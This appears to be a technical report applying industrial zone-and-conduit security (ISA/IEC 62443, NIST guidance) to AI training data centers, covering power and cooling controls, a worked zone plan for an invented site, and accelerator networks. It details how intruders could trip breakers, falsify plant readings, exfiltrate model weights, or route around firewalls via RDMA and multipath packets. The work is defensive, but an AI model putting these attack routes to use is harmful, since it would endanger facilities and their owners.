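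Meta smooths its load with a program that does meaningless arithmetic whenever an accelerator would otherwise be idle. The program can bring each GB200 to nearly 800 watts, or about 66 MW across the cluster. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses caused by training and slowed the job by less than 3%. They had considered starting it only when plant readings showed a dip, but the readings arrived too slowly.

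A single setting in the job's software turns the smoothing on. This is convenient for the researchers, but the site's effect on the grid then depends on the computing side. An intruder who could submit a very large job might leave the smoothing off, or write a job that pulses at a chosen rate. This attack is hypothetical, but it suggests that the plant should have its own protection. *EasyRider* puts its remedy in the electrical path between the grid and the racks, where someone with access only to the job software probably could not disable it.

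### Meter readings and power caps

Meta allows the combined ratings of its power panels to exceed the rating of the switchboard above them. This makes better use of the supply, but the actual load must stay within the switchboard's limit, so Meta uses a program called Dimmer to control it. Dimmer reads the power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. When the load on a switchboard or panel approaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the accelerators it feeds, sparing large jobs where it can.

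Dimmer needs readings from the plant but sends commands only to servers, so the conduit could in principle be one-way, from plant to computing. But Meta collects the readings by *polling*, in which a program requests current values from each device. It does this over Modbus, BACnet and OPC UA, three common protocols for industrial and building equipment. Basic Modbus has no authentication, and a connection that carries a request for a reading can also carry a command to change a setting. If the polling program runs on the computing side, an intruder there might be able to operate plant equipment. A collector inside the plant that polls the devices and sends out copies of the readings, as a factory historian does through a DMZ, would be safer.

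An intruder on the plant side could falsify the readings. If the readings are too low, Dimmer leaves the limits alone while the real load climbs, and a breaker eventually trips. If they are too high, Dimmer slows the servers unnecessarily. In a test, Ardestani and colleagues artificially lowered one device's limit and ran a heavy load for one minute. The lower-priority servers stayed capped for another six minutes. A short burst of false readings could therefore affect servers for several times as long as the burst itself.

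An intruder on the computing side who controlled Dimmer could raise the accelerators' power limits. Meta normally runs its GB200s at 1,020 watts, and the hardware allows 1,200. Raising every accelerator to the maximum would add as much as 15 MW at full load, a tenth of the site's supply. The average main switchboard has planned headroom of only about 100 watts per accelerator, so some breakers would probably trip. In Meta's fallback, each server returns to a safe limit if it stops receiving a regular "heartbeat" signal from the controller. This protects against a crashed controller, but an intruder could keep sending the heartbeat. The breakers would still protect the wiring, but tripping them would cause an outage.

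Dimmer can tolerate some delay. Readings usually arrive in under a second, and servers apply a new limit within another second. A main switchboard can carry a 20% overload for about 45 seconds before it trips, which leaves plenty of time for a firewall or a DMZ server to inspect the traffic.

### Requests from the cluster to the plant

NVIDIA's guide describes a conduit that carries traffic in both directions. The BMS and the computing systems connect to a *broker*, a server that passes messages to the programs that have subscribed to them. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page describes this software, DSX Exchange, as a link between the job schedulers and the power, cooling, building and grid systems. Most messages are readings from the BMS. NVIDIA has also added power to the factors that its cluster software, Mission Control, uses to place jobs, which gives the scheduler another use for plant data.

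Some messages travel from computing to the plant. An AI program can request a different coolant temperature, and the cluster manager, which controls the servers, can request that the BMS cut off coolant or electricity to a rack. The cutoff requests are useful because the BMS can't read the leak sensors inside a server, which report to the server's baseboard management controller. A data diode that let data pass only from plant to computing would block the leak warning.

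NVIDIA leaves the final decision on temperature requests to the BMS. It recommends that the BMS reject values outside set limits, restrict how fast they change, and return to its own settings if the requests or the heartbeat stop. This amounts to the island mode of 62443, because the plant keeps cooling when it loses contact with the cluster.

These limits offer less protection against false requests to isolate a rack, since a yes-or-no request has no range to check. NVIDIA expects the BMS to act on these requests. An intruder who had taken over the cluster manager could ask the BMS to isolate one rack after another, and every message would look legitimate. One remedy would be to cap the number of racks the cluster can isolate in an hour without a person's approval. The cap should reduce safety only slightly, because the plant has its own leak sensors. In NVIDIA's instructions for Mission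 Control, the BMS responds to a leak along a row of racks by cutting power to the whole row and stopping its CDU, without waiting for the cluster manager.

An intruder who controls the building management system (BMS) can already stop the pumps and open the breakers. They can also send misleading data to the computing side through the broker. The BMS publishes a description of every measurement, including its units and rack, so an intruder could leave a reading intact but assign it to the wrong rack. The greater danger is a flaw in the broker or the cluster manager that lets the intruder take over the manager, because old pump controllers would then be a route to the servers that hold the model weights.

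NVIDIA advises operators to give the BMS and each computing program its own branch of the message system and to let each write only to that branch. These rules and a list of the connected zones would make up most of the entry that 62443 requires for a conduit.

NVIDIA's documents differ on who runs the broker. In the BMS guide, the broker is part of NVIDIA's software, and the building contractor only connects to it. In the Mission Control instructions, the customer must provide the broker as part of the BMS. Either arrangement can work, but whoever administers the broker can change its access rules. The intrusion at the Polish wind farms showed the danger of an attacker gaining that power. Under factory practice, the broker would be in a DMZ and have a named owner.

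NVIDIA's Mission Control instructions recommend a firewall and encryption for the broker, to keep plant and office traffic from mixing. The sample configuration requires certificates but uses port 1883, which is conventionally used for unencrypted messages. An installer who copies the example unchanged might not get the recommended protection.

### Remote access for vendors

The companies that supply chillers, generators and battery systems often maintain them remotely. For most of the year a vendor needs only to receive readings, and it needs to send commands only during a repair or an update. In line with the NCSC's advice, an owner can use one conduit that is always open to carry readings out, and another for commands that stays off until a member of staff turns it on.

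An intruder in the vendor's network could use the vendor's link into the data center to change settings or replace firmware. If the vendor uses the same accounts for several data centers, the intruder could reach all of them. An intruder inside the data center might use the link to attack the vendor and then its other customers.

The security company Claroty says that data center operators rarely connect plant equipment directly to the internet, but attackers inside the building's networks are often only "one hop" from an exposed device. It lists vendors' remote access and remote management services among the indirect routes to this equipment. TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports thousands of exposed industrial controllers near data centers, but some may belong to neighboring businesses. Both companies sell security products, and neither finding shows how often intruders use these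 routes.

### Guidance for AI facilities

Public statements about using ISA/IEC 62443 for the power and cooling of an AI data center are hard to find. Ardestani and colleagues give one of the fullest public accounts of such a plant, but they write about power and performance and cite neither 62443 nor NIST's OT guide. NVIDIA's advice on firewalls, certificates and access rules overlaps with 62443, but it covers only one conduit and does not include a zone plan for the site.

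The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that common security standards were not designed for AI training. Its summary gives general IT and AI standards as examples, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53. The paper also says that attacks through OT become more relevant when the adversary is a state. This seems right, since a criminal who wants to sell a model's weights gains little by stopping a chiller, but a government might want to delay a rival's training run.

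NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computing side and leaves the OT for power and cooling to "a correlative initiative". The draft gives no title or date for that initiative, and NIST seems to have published nothing from it by early October 2026.

Two other NIST projects cover some of the same topics. NIST began revising its OT guide in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), and expects to release a draft later in 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026), the new edition may cover building automation in more detail. NIST is also preparing security guidance for the owners and designers of building systems. Either project could supply what the July draft leaves out, but NIST has not said that it plans this.

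The National Security Agency issued guidance on zero trust for OT in October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the guidance is mainly for national security systems and the defense industry, so it may matter to AI companies with military contracts. Other owners can already use the current NIST guide and the risk assessment in part 3-2 of 62443 to divide the plant into zones, but they will have to write their own rules for newer connections, such as a cluster manager that can send the plant a request to cut power to a rack.

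## NIST's four zones for AI data centers

Supercomputers and AI clusters both have thousands of servers on a fast network, a large shared store of data, and a scheduler. NIST divided supercomputers into four zones in 2024 and applied the same four to AI data centers in its July 2026 draft. These zones are the closest that official guidance comes to a zone plan for the computing side, although NIST does not present them as an application of ISA/IEC 62443.

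### The guidance for supercomputers

NIST's four zones come from *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to high-performance computing (HPC), or supercomputing. The guide groups the parts of a system by function. The computing zone runs the jobs, and the data storage zone keeps the files. Users and administrators log in through the access zone. The management zone contains the scheduler, the configuration systems and the logs. NIST intends the guide as a conceptual aid, "not a checklist of requirements".

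The guide strongly recommends using separate physical networks for segmentation. Guo and colleagues describe a management network for authorized administrators only, a high-performance network for the computing and storage zones, and additional networks as needed, such as one that lets users reach the servers running their jobs. These networks don't match the four zones (the high-performance network covers two), so a diagram of the zones doesn't show which machines can contact each other.

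NIST followed the guide with an *overlay*, a set of adjustments to its general catalogue of security controls. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), started from the 287 controls that NIST recommends for moderate-impact systems, added one, and adjusted 60 of the total for supercomputers. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. It also adjusts 60 controls, according to its abstract (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

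The 2025 draft is most specific about who may enter each zone. Users can log in to the access zone and to the servers that the scheduler has assigned them. Only administrators can log in to the management and storage zones. Users read and write their files through a storage service. Permission to enter one zone does not automatically apply to another.

Guo and colleagues give less attention to the borders between zones. They add no supercomputer-specific guidance to the boundary protection control, which includes denying traffic by default. They also treat the four zones as one component, so a connection between two zones counts as internal. Under 62443, the same connection would be a conduit and need its own entry.

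### What the 2026 draft changes in each zone

Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones and describe how AI changes their contents. Their text is still a draft, and comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. It analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations but sets no requirements. Requirements will probably come later, since NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, which announces a July 2026 workshop, describes a wider effort to develop standards for AI data centers.

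The *computing zone* of an AI data center prepares training data, trains models and answers users' requests. Its accelerators sit much closer together than those of a supercomputer, and according to the draft, hardware is expected to fail every day and sometimes every hour. Operators may rent the same accelerators to several customers. If the software does not clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left, which could include part of a model.

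The main change in the *data storage zone* is from file systems to object storage. A supercomputer usually has a parallel file system, in which many storage servers act together as one very fast disk. Object storage has no files or folders, and its two basic operations are storing an object and fetching it. The zone also exchanges more data with the outside. Training data come in from external sources, finished models may go out, and some AI services look up documents in outside databases before they answer. Guo and Tomlinson consider it very important to categorize the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and model weights. They don't supply the categories, which an owner would need before drawing zones by shared requirements.

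The *access zone* handles much more than it does in a supercomputer. It gains an AI gateway, a server that receives requests from outside programs, passes them to the right model, limits their number and filters their content. Attackers can use the gateway for *distillation*, sending a model huge numbers of ordinary questions and training a cheaper copy on the answers. A firewall rule can't stop this because each question looks legitimate, so the draft recommends logging requests and answers to find the pattern. The zone also contains data transfer nodes, which are servers that move large files in and out. For some high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting how fast data can cross the gateways.

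The *management zone* keeps its old tasks and takes on more monitoring, because more people use the site and the models are worth more. Its staff watch for harmful prompts and data theft and keep records for auditors. The zone also connects to the servers' baseboard management controllers. According to the draft, known flaws let an intruder take over a controller remotely and move from there into the server.

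Two cases fit the four zones poorly. The first is an AI gateway, which controls requests and may sit in the computing zone with the machines it protects if AI agents need to call models from there. The second is training one model across several data centers, as some companies do. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between sites, but they do not assign that link to a zone.

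### Firewalls and trust inside the network

Guo and Tomlinson consider firewalls and virtual private networks (VPNs), which give outside users an encrypted link into a network, often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply chain attacks. In each case, the attacker's traffic comes from a permitted source under a valid identity, so a boundary that checks only those two things lets it through. They count AI agents as insiders because agents act on their own with access they have been given. As an example of a supply chain attack, they cite the use of a malicious package called torchtriton in December 2022 to target PyTorch, a widely used AI library. A server that installs such a package downloads it from an approved source.

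The draft cites no incidents in which a firewall failed this way, but the attack on the large Polish heat plant supports its argument, because the intruders used the same route as the staff.

The proposed remedy combines zero trust with newer hardware. A *hardware root of trust* is a fixed component that checks a server's software before it runs, so it can detect altered firmware. *Confidential computing* processes data in a protected part of the chip, where even the site's administrators should be unable to read them. This would help most against insiders, because administrators can otherwise read the data on every server.

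According to Guo and Tomlinson, zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This seems too strong, because a training job has to read the weights and its credentials allow it to. An intruder who takes over the job will pass every check, at least until somebody notices what the job is doing. Zero trust does help when the compromised component, such as a login server, doesn't need the weights.

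The July draft also conflicts somewhat with the supercomputer overlay that NIST plans to build on. The July draft calls for strict and continuous authentication of every user, device and application. In the 2025 draft of the overlay, Guo and colleagues require a second authentication factor at the entrance but let users move between servers inside without another. They observe that operators often set systems never to ask users to log in again, because a prompt in the middle of a long job would disrupt it. They also doubt that encrypting internal traffic is practical yet, and suggest instead a private network that outsiders cannot reach.

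An operator who follows the overlay therefore still depends heavily on the perimeter. One compromise would be to do the checks when a job starts. The scheduler would verify the researcher and the code, each server would prove that its firmware is unaltered, and the job would then run for days without interruption. An intruder could take over a server that has already passed during that time, so the site would still need good monitoring and boundaries around the cluster.

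### Ranking the four zones

NIST groups systems into zones by function and does not rank the zones, so the table's placement of them on Purdue levels is an interpretation.

| NIST zone | Nearest Purdue level | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 3.5, the DMZ | It stands between outside networks and the rest of the system | People log in and work there |
| Management | 3 and 2 | It schedules the work and supervises the machines | It can rewrite the firmware of every machine |
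| Computing | 1 and 0 | It carries out work that other zones order | It runs programs that users wrote |
| Data storage | None | A historian at level 3 also stores data | It holds the raw material and the finished product |

Of the four zones, the access zone is most like its industrial counterpart, the DMZ. In the supercomputer guide, it is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks, and users go through it to reach anything else. Nobody works on the servers in a plant's DMZ, but many users share a supercomputer's login servers, and Guo and colleagues note that one user can see another's commands and jobs.

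The other zones cause more trouble. NIST's OT guide recommends connections only between adjacent levels, so four levels in a column have three permitted connections. Four zones can form six pairs, and a supercomputer uses all of them:

- Users on the access zone's login servers submit jobs to the scheduler in management, open sessions on the computing servers and fetch files from storage.
- Administrators in the management zone configure both the computing and the storage servers.
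- The computing servers read and write files in storage throughout a job.

Three of these six connections skip a level, whatever order an engineer chooses for the zones. A site could remove one or two of them, but the computing zone must connect to storage, and the management zone must connect to both.

A single ranking works in a factory because equipment at lower levels is usually further from the internet, takes commands from the levels above and can do more physical harm. In an AI data center, different criteria give different rankings. The management zone controls every other zone but need not hold any model weights, while the most valuable files on the site are in the storage zone, which controls nothing. The computing zone takes instructions from the scheduler, runs code from many people and has the weights in memory.

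NIST itself has ranked the zones for narrower purposes, and the rankings differ. In the overlay draft, Guo and colleagues describe storage and management as "more privileged and protected" than the zones where users run software. For logging, they rank management first, then access, then storage and computing. The access zone is below storage in the first ranking and above it in the second. Both rankings make sense, since records are especially useful at the entrance, but an owner can't combine them into one set of levels.

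An intruder at the bottom may also gain control of everything above. The supercomputer guide warns that administrator rights on one computing server may amount to administrator rights on all systems, depending on the configuration. Most of the file systems it covers rely on the connected server to enforce permissions, so an attacker's machine that connects by posing as a legitimate server controls all the data. The guide adds that administrator privileges on storage cannot be effectively separated from those on the computers it serves, so a border between the two zones is weaker than it looks on a diagram.

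### Gaps in the common standards

The Foundation for American Innovation reached a related conclusion in February 2026, before either of NIST's latest documents. Its gap analysis covers single-owner, single-tenant sites that train frontier models. The foundation argues that common standards are written for data centers where the important traffic enters or leaves the site and a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between servers within the site, which makes segmentation and inspection less useful, and the networks between accelerators have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules.

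The argument about inspection is convincing, but the one about segmentation is weaker because a zone boundary is not meant to control traffic inside the zone. Controllers in a factory's production cell also communicate freely. An AI cluster is a larger zone, however, so an intruder on one server may be able to reach thousands of others that hold parts of the same model. Segmentation can still limit who gets into the cluster and what leaves it.

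The Foundation ranks the management plane highest, which includes the baseboard controllers and the software that runs the cluster. It recommends treating this plane as "Tier-0", a term from office IT for systems whose compromise gives control of the rest. It also recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system because of what it contains.

Like NIST, the Foundation prefers an overlay to a completely new standard. But the Foundation would start from the controls for high-impact systems, while NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate set. NIST chose the moderate set so that many kinds of supercomputer could use the overlay, and operators can add controls to it. The high set seems a better starting point for a site that holds the weights of a frontier model. The July draft does not specify which set to use.

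### A worked zone plan for an invented site

The following example applies the steps of ISA/IEC 62443-3-2 to a hypothetical training site. Every figure for the site is an assumption.

#### Scope and initial risk

One company owns the site and is its only tenant. The company is training a model with a trillion weights for 90 days on 2,000 servers with eight accelerators each, 16,000 in all. The weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), and the job saves a 14 TB checkpoint every hour. The finished weights go to another site that serves users.

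The system under consideration consists of the servers, storage, networks and administrative tools. It excludes the power and cooling plant, the office network and the other site, but the plan includes the connections to them.

The initial assessment assumes that no protections exist. At $2 per accelerator-hour, losing an hour of computing costs $32,000, and losing the whole run costs about $69 million. The owner will tolerate a one-day stoppage, which would cost about $768,000, but not the theft of nearly finished weights, an undetected change to the model or the loss of all checkpoints. An intruder could cause any of these on an unprotected site, so the plan needs a detailed assessment.

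#### From four zones to seven

NIST's four zones serve as the first partition. The detailed assessment then finds reasons to change three of them.

The access zone has to carry about a gigabyte (GB) of charts and messages a day for researchers, as well as copies of the weights that leave for testing at 2,000 GB a week. If both use the same exit, its limit must be high enough for the weights. An intruder would need 2,000 days to copy the weights through a separate exit for researchers capped at 1 GB a day. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten this to 500 days, which is still longer than the training run. The large files therefore get their own *transfer* zone.

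The management zone contains systems with different users, so it is split. The scheduler accepts requests from researchers all day, and a flaw in it should not let anyone rewrite firmware. The baseboard controllers and the servers that command them therefore move to a *hardware control* zone. The intruders at the Polish wind farms erased the evidence of their attack. To prevent an intruder who takes over the scheduler from doing the same, the logs move to a *monitoring* zone with its own administrators.

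Storage also contains two kinds of data, training data and saved models. Every training server must read the training data, so it goes on fast disks in the computing zone, with a list of checksums kept in the management zone to reveal altered files. Checkpoints and finished weights go into a separate *model storage* zone, which can forbid edits to old checkpoints because nobody has a good reason to make them. An owner more worried about poisoned training data might create an eighth zone for that data.

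The result is seven zones: access, transfer, management, hardware control, computing, model storage and monitoring.

#### The conduits

The table lists the permitted flows between zones, and the boundaries block everything else.

| Source | Destination | Direction | Protocol | Volume per day | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Access | Both ways | HTTPS, SSH | 5 GB in, 1 GB out | Second factor; cap on outbound data |
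| Office network | Management | Both ways | SSH | Under 1 GB | Separate jump host for administrators; recorded sessions |
| Access | Management | Both ways | Scheduler's interface over TLS | Under 6 GB | Job requests in; status, charts and messages out |
| Data preparation site | Transfer | One way | HTTPS | Up to 10 TB | One listed sender; malware scan |
| Transfer | Computing | One way | Object storage over TLS | Up to 10 TB | Computing side pulls; checksums |
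| Management | All zones except hardware control and monitoring | Both ways | TLS | Up to 40 TB | Signed software only |
| Management | Hardware control | Both ways | Redfish, a standard for remote server control | Under 1 GB | Second person approves new firmware and mass restarts |
| Hardware control | Computing, model storage | Both ways | Links inside each server | Under 1 GB | Signed firmware; servers cannot administer their own controllers |
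| Computing | Model storage | Both ways | Object storage over TLS | 336 TB written | Job can add and read checkpoints but not change or delete them |
| Model storage | Transfer | One way | Object storage over TLS | 2 TB, once a week | Two approvals; encryption before release |
| Transfer | Inference site | One way | HTTPS | 2 TB, once a week | Link off at other times |
| All other zones | Monitoring | One way | Syslog over TLS | 200 GB | Senders cannot read or delete logs |
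| Monitoring | Security staff in the office | One way | HTTPS | Under 0.1 GB | Alerts only; cap on volume |
| Plant's message broker | Management | Both ways | MQTT over TLS | Under 1 GB | Listed readings and requests only |

The files and messages move one way, but the protocols still send acknowledgments back, so a firewall enforces the direction. A data diode would be safer for the logs, which need no reply if the sender uses a suitable protocol.

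Some controls have to be in the servers because the largest flow, from computing to model storage, is too fast for most firewalls to inspect. If the job may pause for only a minute to save 14 TB, the link must carry about 233 GB, or nearly 1.9 terabits, a second. The storage servers therefore have to check each request themselves, which is easier with object storage than with a parallel file system because object storage has few operations to permit or refuse. They also delete old checkpoints on a fixed schedule, since keeping all 2,160 would take about 30 petabytes.

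If the data center sent 200 GB of logs to the office every day, an intruder could hide the model weights among them and get them all out in ten days. The monitoring zone therefore keeps the logs on site and sends out only alerts. This makes investigations harder, because security staff have to come to the site to read the full records.

Researchers have no conduit from the access zone to the computing zone, so they can submit jobs and read the results but can't log in to a training server. Many researchers would object, with some reason, because this makes faults much harder to find. Administrators have their own route into the management zone, as the overlay draft recommends. The older supercomputer guide describes administrators logging in through the access zone first, which would expose them to anyone who had taken over a login server.

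#### Target levels for two zones

The owner then sets an IEC 62443 target security level for each zone under each of the seven foundational requirements. Model storage and hardware control are useful to compare because the Foundation for American Innovation would give both special protection.

| Foundational requirement | Model storage | Hardware control |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 4 | 4 |
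| Use control | 4 | 4 |
| System integrity | 3 | 4 |
| Data confidentiality | 4 | 2 |
| Restricted data flow | 4 | 4 |
| Timely response to events | 3 | 3 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 2 |

Both zones would attract state attackers with plenty of time, so both have a target of 4 for identity, use and data flow. Hardware control needs the higher target for integrity because altered firmware runs beneath the software that would detect it. The other zone's target can be lower because a stored checksum can reveal an altered checkpoint, and the job can restart from an older copy.

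Model storage needs more confidentiality than hardware control, which holds mostly temperatures and power readings. An intruder in hardware control could use a controller to break into a server and read the weights, but the plan counts that danger under use control and integrity. Storage also needs higher availability. Training servers can run for a while without remote control, but a job that cannot save checkpoints loses all its recent work at the next failure.

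Model storage has the higher target on two requirements and hardware control has it on one, so neither zone ranks above the other overall. Giving each zone a single level would hide the reasons for protecting it.

The owner then checks the achieved levels against the targets. If model storage ran on a file system that trusted every connected server, it would fall far short of level 4 for use control, and the owner would have to replace the file system or accept the risk in writing. The person accountable for the site signs the final document, which records the conduit table, the targets and the assumptions, including that the makers' firmware signatures are sound and that at most one of the two approvers is dishonest.

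### Judgments the standard leaves to the owner

Defining the scope, zones and conduits needed little adaptation. Traffic at this site is about as predictable as a factory's because one job runs for three months. Island mode also suits the site well, because once the training data have arrived, the owner can disconnect the office and the other site without stopping the job. A cluster shared by hundreds of researchers would be harder to plan. The overlay draft acknowledges that where users write their own programs, even keeping a list of permitted software may be impractical.

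Estimating the initial risk required more invention. An industrial owner can usually express harm as injuries, pollution or lost production. The theft of a model fits none of these well, since the owner still has the model and can keep working. The cost of the training run gives a minimum figure for what the thief gains, but it leaves out the owner's lost lead and any harm to other people if the thief misuses the model. The standard gives no method for pricing either.

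Some assets do not fit neatly into one zone. A baseboard controller belongs to the hardware control zone but sits on the same circuit board as a server in the computing zone. The conduit between them is a few centimeters long and has no room for a firewall, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer to have secured both ends. The plan also uses Cisco's narrower definition of a conduit, so it does not list the accelerator network, the busiest on the site, as a separate conduit.

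Setting the target levels also means deciding whether boundaries should fail closed, which 62443 calls for from level 3 up. If the boundary around model storage fails closed, it stops all traffic, and the training job can't save its progress. Under the standard, security measures must not harm essential functions, but the owner has to decide whether continuous training is one. In this plan the boundary fails closed, because an interruption costs $32,000 an hour, much less than the weights are worth. A company racing a competitor to a release might choose differently.

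Finally, someone has to approve the plan. In a factory, this is usually the person responsible for the process. At an AI company, the head of research may be responsible for the training run, the head of security for the weights, and a facilities manager for the building, and each would accept different risks. A rented cluster involves more parties, and Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the data center's operator wants protection from both groups' code. The invented site avoids this conflict only because one company owns everything.

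## The accelerator network of a training cluster

The accelerator network carries far more traffic than firewalls can inspect, which is probably the best reason to doubt that industrial zoning suits the computing side of an AI data center. Meta and OpenAI have both described their accelerator networks in detail, and their descriptions help show which controls are still practical with this much traffic.

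### Meta's two networks

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a 24,000-GPU cluster on which Meta trained a large version of its Llama 3 model. Each training server contains eight accelerators and connects to two separate networks. The front-end network brings in training data from storage and carries checkpoints and logs. The accelerator network, which Meta calls the back-end network, carries traffic between accelerators. Each accelerator has its own 400 Gb/s network card for the back end, and the server has other cards for the front end.

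On the back end, a switch in each rack connects to a second layer of switches, and together they form what Meta calls an "AI Zone". This is a unit of cabling, not a zone in the 62443 sense. Any accelerator in an AI Zone can send data to any other in the same AI Zone at full speed. A third layer joins several AI Zones in one building. This layer has less capacity, so the scheduler arranges each job to send as little as possible across it.

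Meta separated the two networks for engineering reasons. Gangidi and colleagues expected them to evolve independently and wanted to keep other traffic away from RDMA, which is sensitive to delay. The separation also helps security because the back end connects only the accelerators' cards. A thief who gathered the weights over it would normally still have to send them out through the front end, where the owner can put a boundary. But an intruder who controls a server can move between the networks, because every server is on both.

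Future clusters may not keep the two apart. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI and supercomputer networks, also supports running both on the same equipment. Sharing would save cables and switches, but the boundary would then depend on settings instead of wiring.

### OpenAI's larger network

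*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, which OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest clusters. A conventional network for 100,000 accelerators with 800 Gb/s cards could need four layers of switches. This design instead splits each card into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connects each port to a separate parallel network, called a *plane*. A switch that served 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can serve 512 at 100 Gb/s, so two layers are enough for 131,072 accelerators.

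Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a new protocol, spreads the packets of a single transfer over hundreds of paths. The packets arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belong. The sending network card chooses the route and writes the list of switches into the packet's address. The switches follow a fixed table that the operator sets at installation. If a packet is lost, the card assumes that the path has failed and stops using it within tens of microseconds. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), MRC runs on all of the company's largest supercomputers with NVIDIA GB200 accelerators, including its site in Abilene, Texas.

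This design makes a firewall in the middle of the network nearly useless. A firewall on one path would receive only some of the packets in each transfer. If it blocked one, the sending card would treat the loss as a sign of a broken path and route around the firewall. An intruder who controlled a server could also avoid the firewall deliberately, because the sender picks the route. The owner therefore has to enforce rules where every packet must pass, in the network cards or the switches directly attached to them.

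### All-reduce and all-to-all

An all-reduce adds up the *gradients*, the changes to the weights that each accelerator calculates from its share of the data. A *ring all-reduce* divides this work evenly. Each accelerator sends only to its neighbor on one side and receives only from its neighbor on the other. The simplest method, sending all the gradients to one accelerator that adds them and returns the totals, would overload that accelerator's link.

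Suppose accelerators A, B and C each hold three numbers, and all need the total for each position. They are connected in a ring, so A sends to B, B sends to C, and C sends to A. In the first step, A sends its first number, B its second and C its third, and each receiver adds what arrives to its own number in that position. In the second step, each accelerator passes on its new sum, and the receiver again adds its own number. Each accelerator now has one finished total. In the last two steps, they pass the finished totals around the ring, and each receiver overwrites its old number.

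| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After step 2 | 1, **15**, 12 | 5, 5, **18** | **12**, 13, 9 |
| After step 3 | **12**, **15**, 12 | 5, **15**, **18** | **12**, 13, **18** |
| After step 4 | **12**, **15**, **18** | **12**, **15**, **18** | **12**, **15**, **18** |

The same method works for any number of accelerators *N* and any amount of data *D*. Each accelerator divides its data into *N* equal pieces and sends one piece, of size *D*/*N*, in each step. Adding up the pieces takes *N* − 1 steps, and distributing the totals takes another *N* − 1. Each accelerator therefore sends

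2 × (N − 1) × D / N

In the example above, this is four thirds of the original data. For any large ring, it is almost exactly twice the data. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the time needed to distribute the totals, the second half of this process, on a network with two speeds. With only one accelerator per server, the formula reduces to (*N* − 1) × *D* / *N* divided by the speed of the link. Adding up the pieces takes equally long, so the whole all-reduce takes twice that time.

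A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each. In a ring all-reduce across 1,024 accelerators, each one sends 2 × 1,023 / 1,024 × 140 GB, or about 280 GB. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB a second, so the all-reduce takes about 5.6 seconds.

Real jobs usually spend less time exchanging gradients because they split the model. If each of 128 servers splits the model evenly across its eight accelerators, every accelerator has 17.5 GB of gradients and exchanges them only with the 127 accelerators in other servers that hold the same part. It then sends about 35 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds. The software also starts sending the first gradients while the accelerators are still computing the rest.

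An *all-to-all* moves data without adding it. Each accelerator divides its data into *N* pieces and sends a different piece to each of the others. If A, B and C start with the same numbers as before, A ends with 1, 4 and 7, B with 2, 5 and 8, and C with 3, 6 and 9. Each accelerator sends (*N* − 1)/*N* of its data, half as much as in an all-reduce, but sends it to all the others instead of to one neighbor.

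Mixture-of-experts models need all-to-all communication. Parts of such a model consist of many small networks, called experts, which usually sit on different accelerators. The model routes each piece of text to a few experts, so the accelerators must send data to those experts and return the results. Nobody knows in advance which experts will be needed, so every accelerator must be able to reach all of them.

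### The limits of firewalls

A cluster with 100,000 links of 400 Gb/s can carry 40,000 terabits a second (Tb/s). Assuming a round figure of 1 Tb/s for a large firewall, the owner would need 40,000 firewalls to inspect all that traffic. Firewalls ten times as fast would reduce the number to 4,000, which is still impractical. Planning for average traffic would not help much, because Gangidi and colleagues report that training traffic comes in bursts that can fill a network card's whole link.

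The switches in OpenAI's design handle 51.2 Tb/s each, so fewer than 800 of them match the total capacity of those 40,000 firewalls. A switch is faster because it reads only the packet's header and forwards the rest unexamined. It could also compare a few header fields with a list and drop packets from unlisted senders. At these speeds, it is therefore practical to restrict who may communicate but not what they may send.

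Inspecting the contents of packets on the accelerator network would achieve little. An office firewall checks packets for known malware or forbidden commands, but the packets on an accelerator network contain long lists of numbers, and a harmful gradient looks much like a harmless one.

### How RDMA bypasses the host firewall

Most servers also have their own firewall in the operating system. In ordinary networking, the network card passes each packet to the operating system, the firewall checks it, and the operating system copies the data to the program. With RDMA, the card writes the data directly into the program's memory, so the operating system never handles the packet and the firewall can't check it. In Meta's servers, the card can write directly into the accelerator's memory, so the data don't pass through the server's main memory either.

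The network card does some checking instead. Before a program can receive data by RDMA, it must register a region of memory with the operating system and the card, and the card issues a *remote key* for that region. The program gives this key to the machines that will send it data. The card then accepts a write only if the packet carries the right key and an address inside the region. The operating system can refuse to register the region, but it takes no part in the transfers that follow registration.

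A remote key works like a password that the sender repeats in its messages. In MRC, every data packet contains both the key and the memory address, so anyone who can capture a packet on an unencrypted network can read them. An attacker would also have to imitate an existing connection, but the packet contains the numbers needed for that too.

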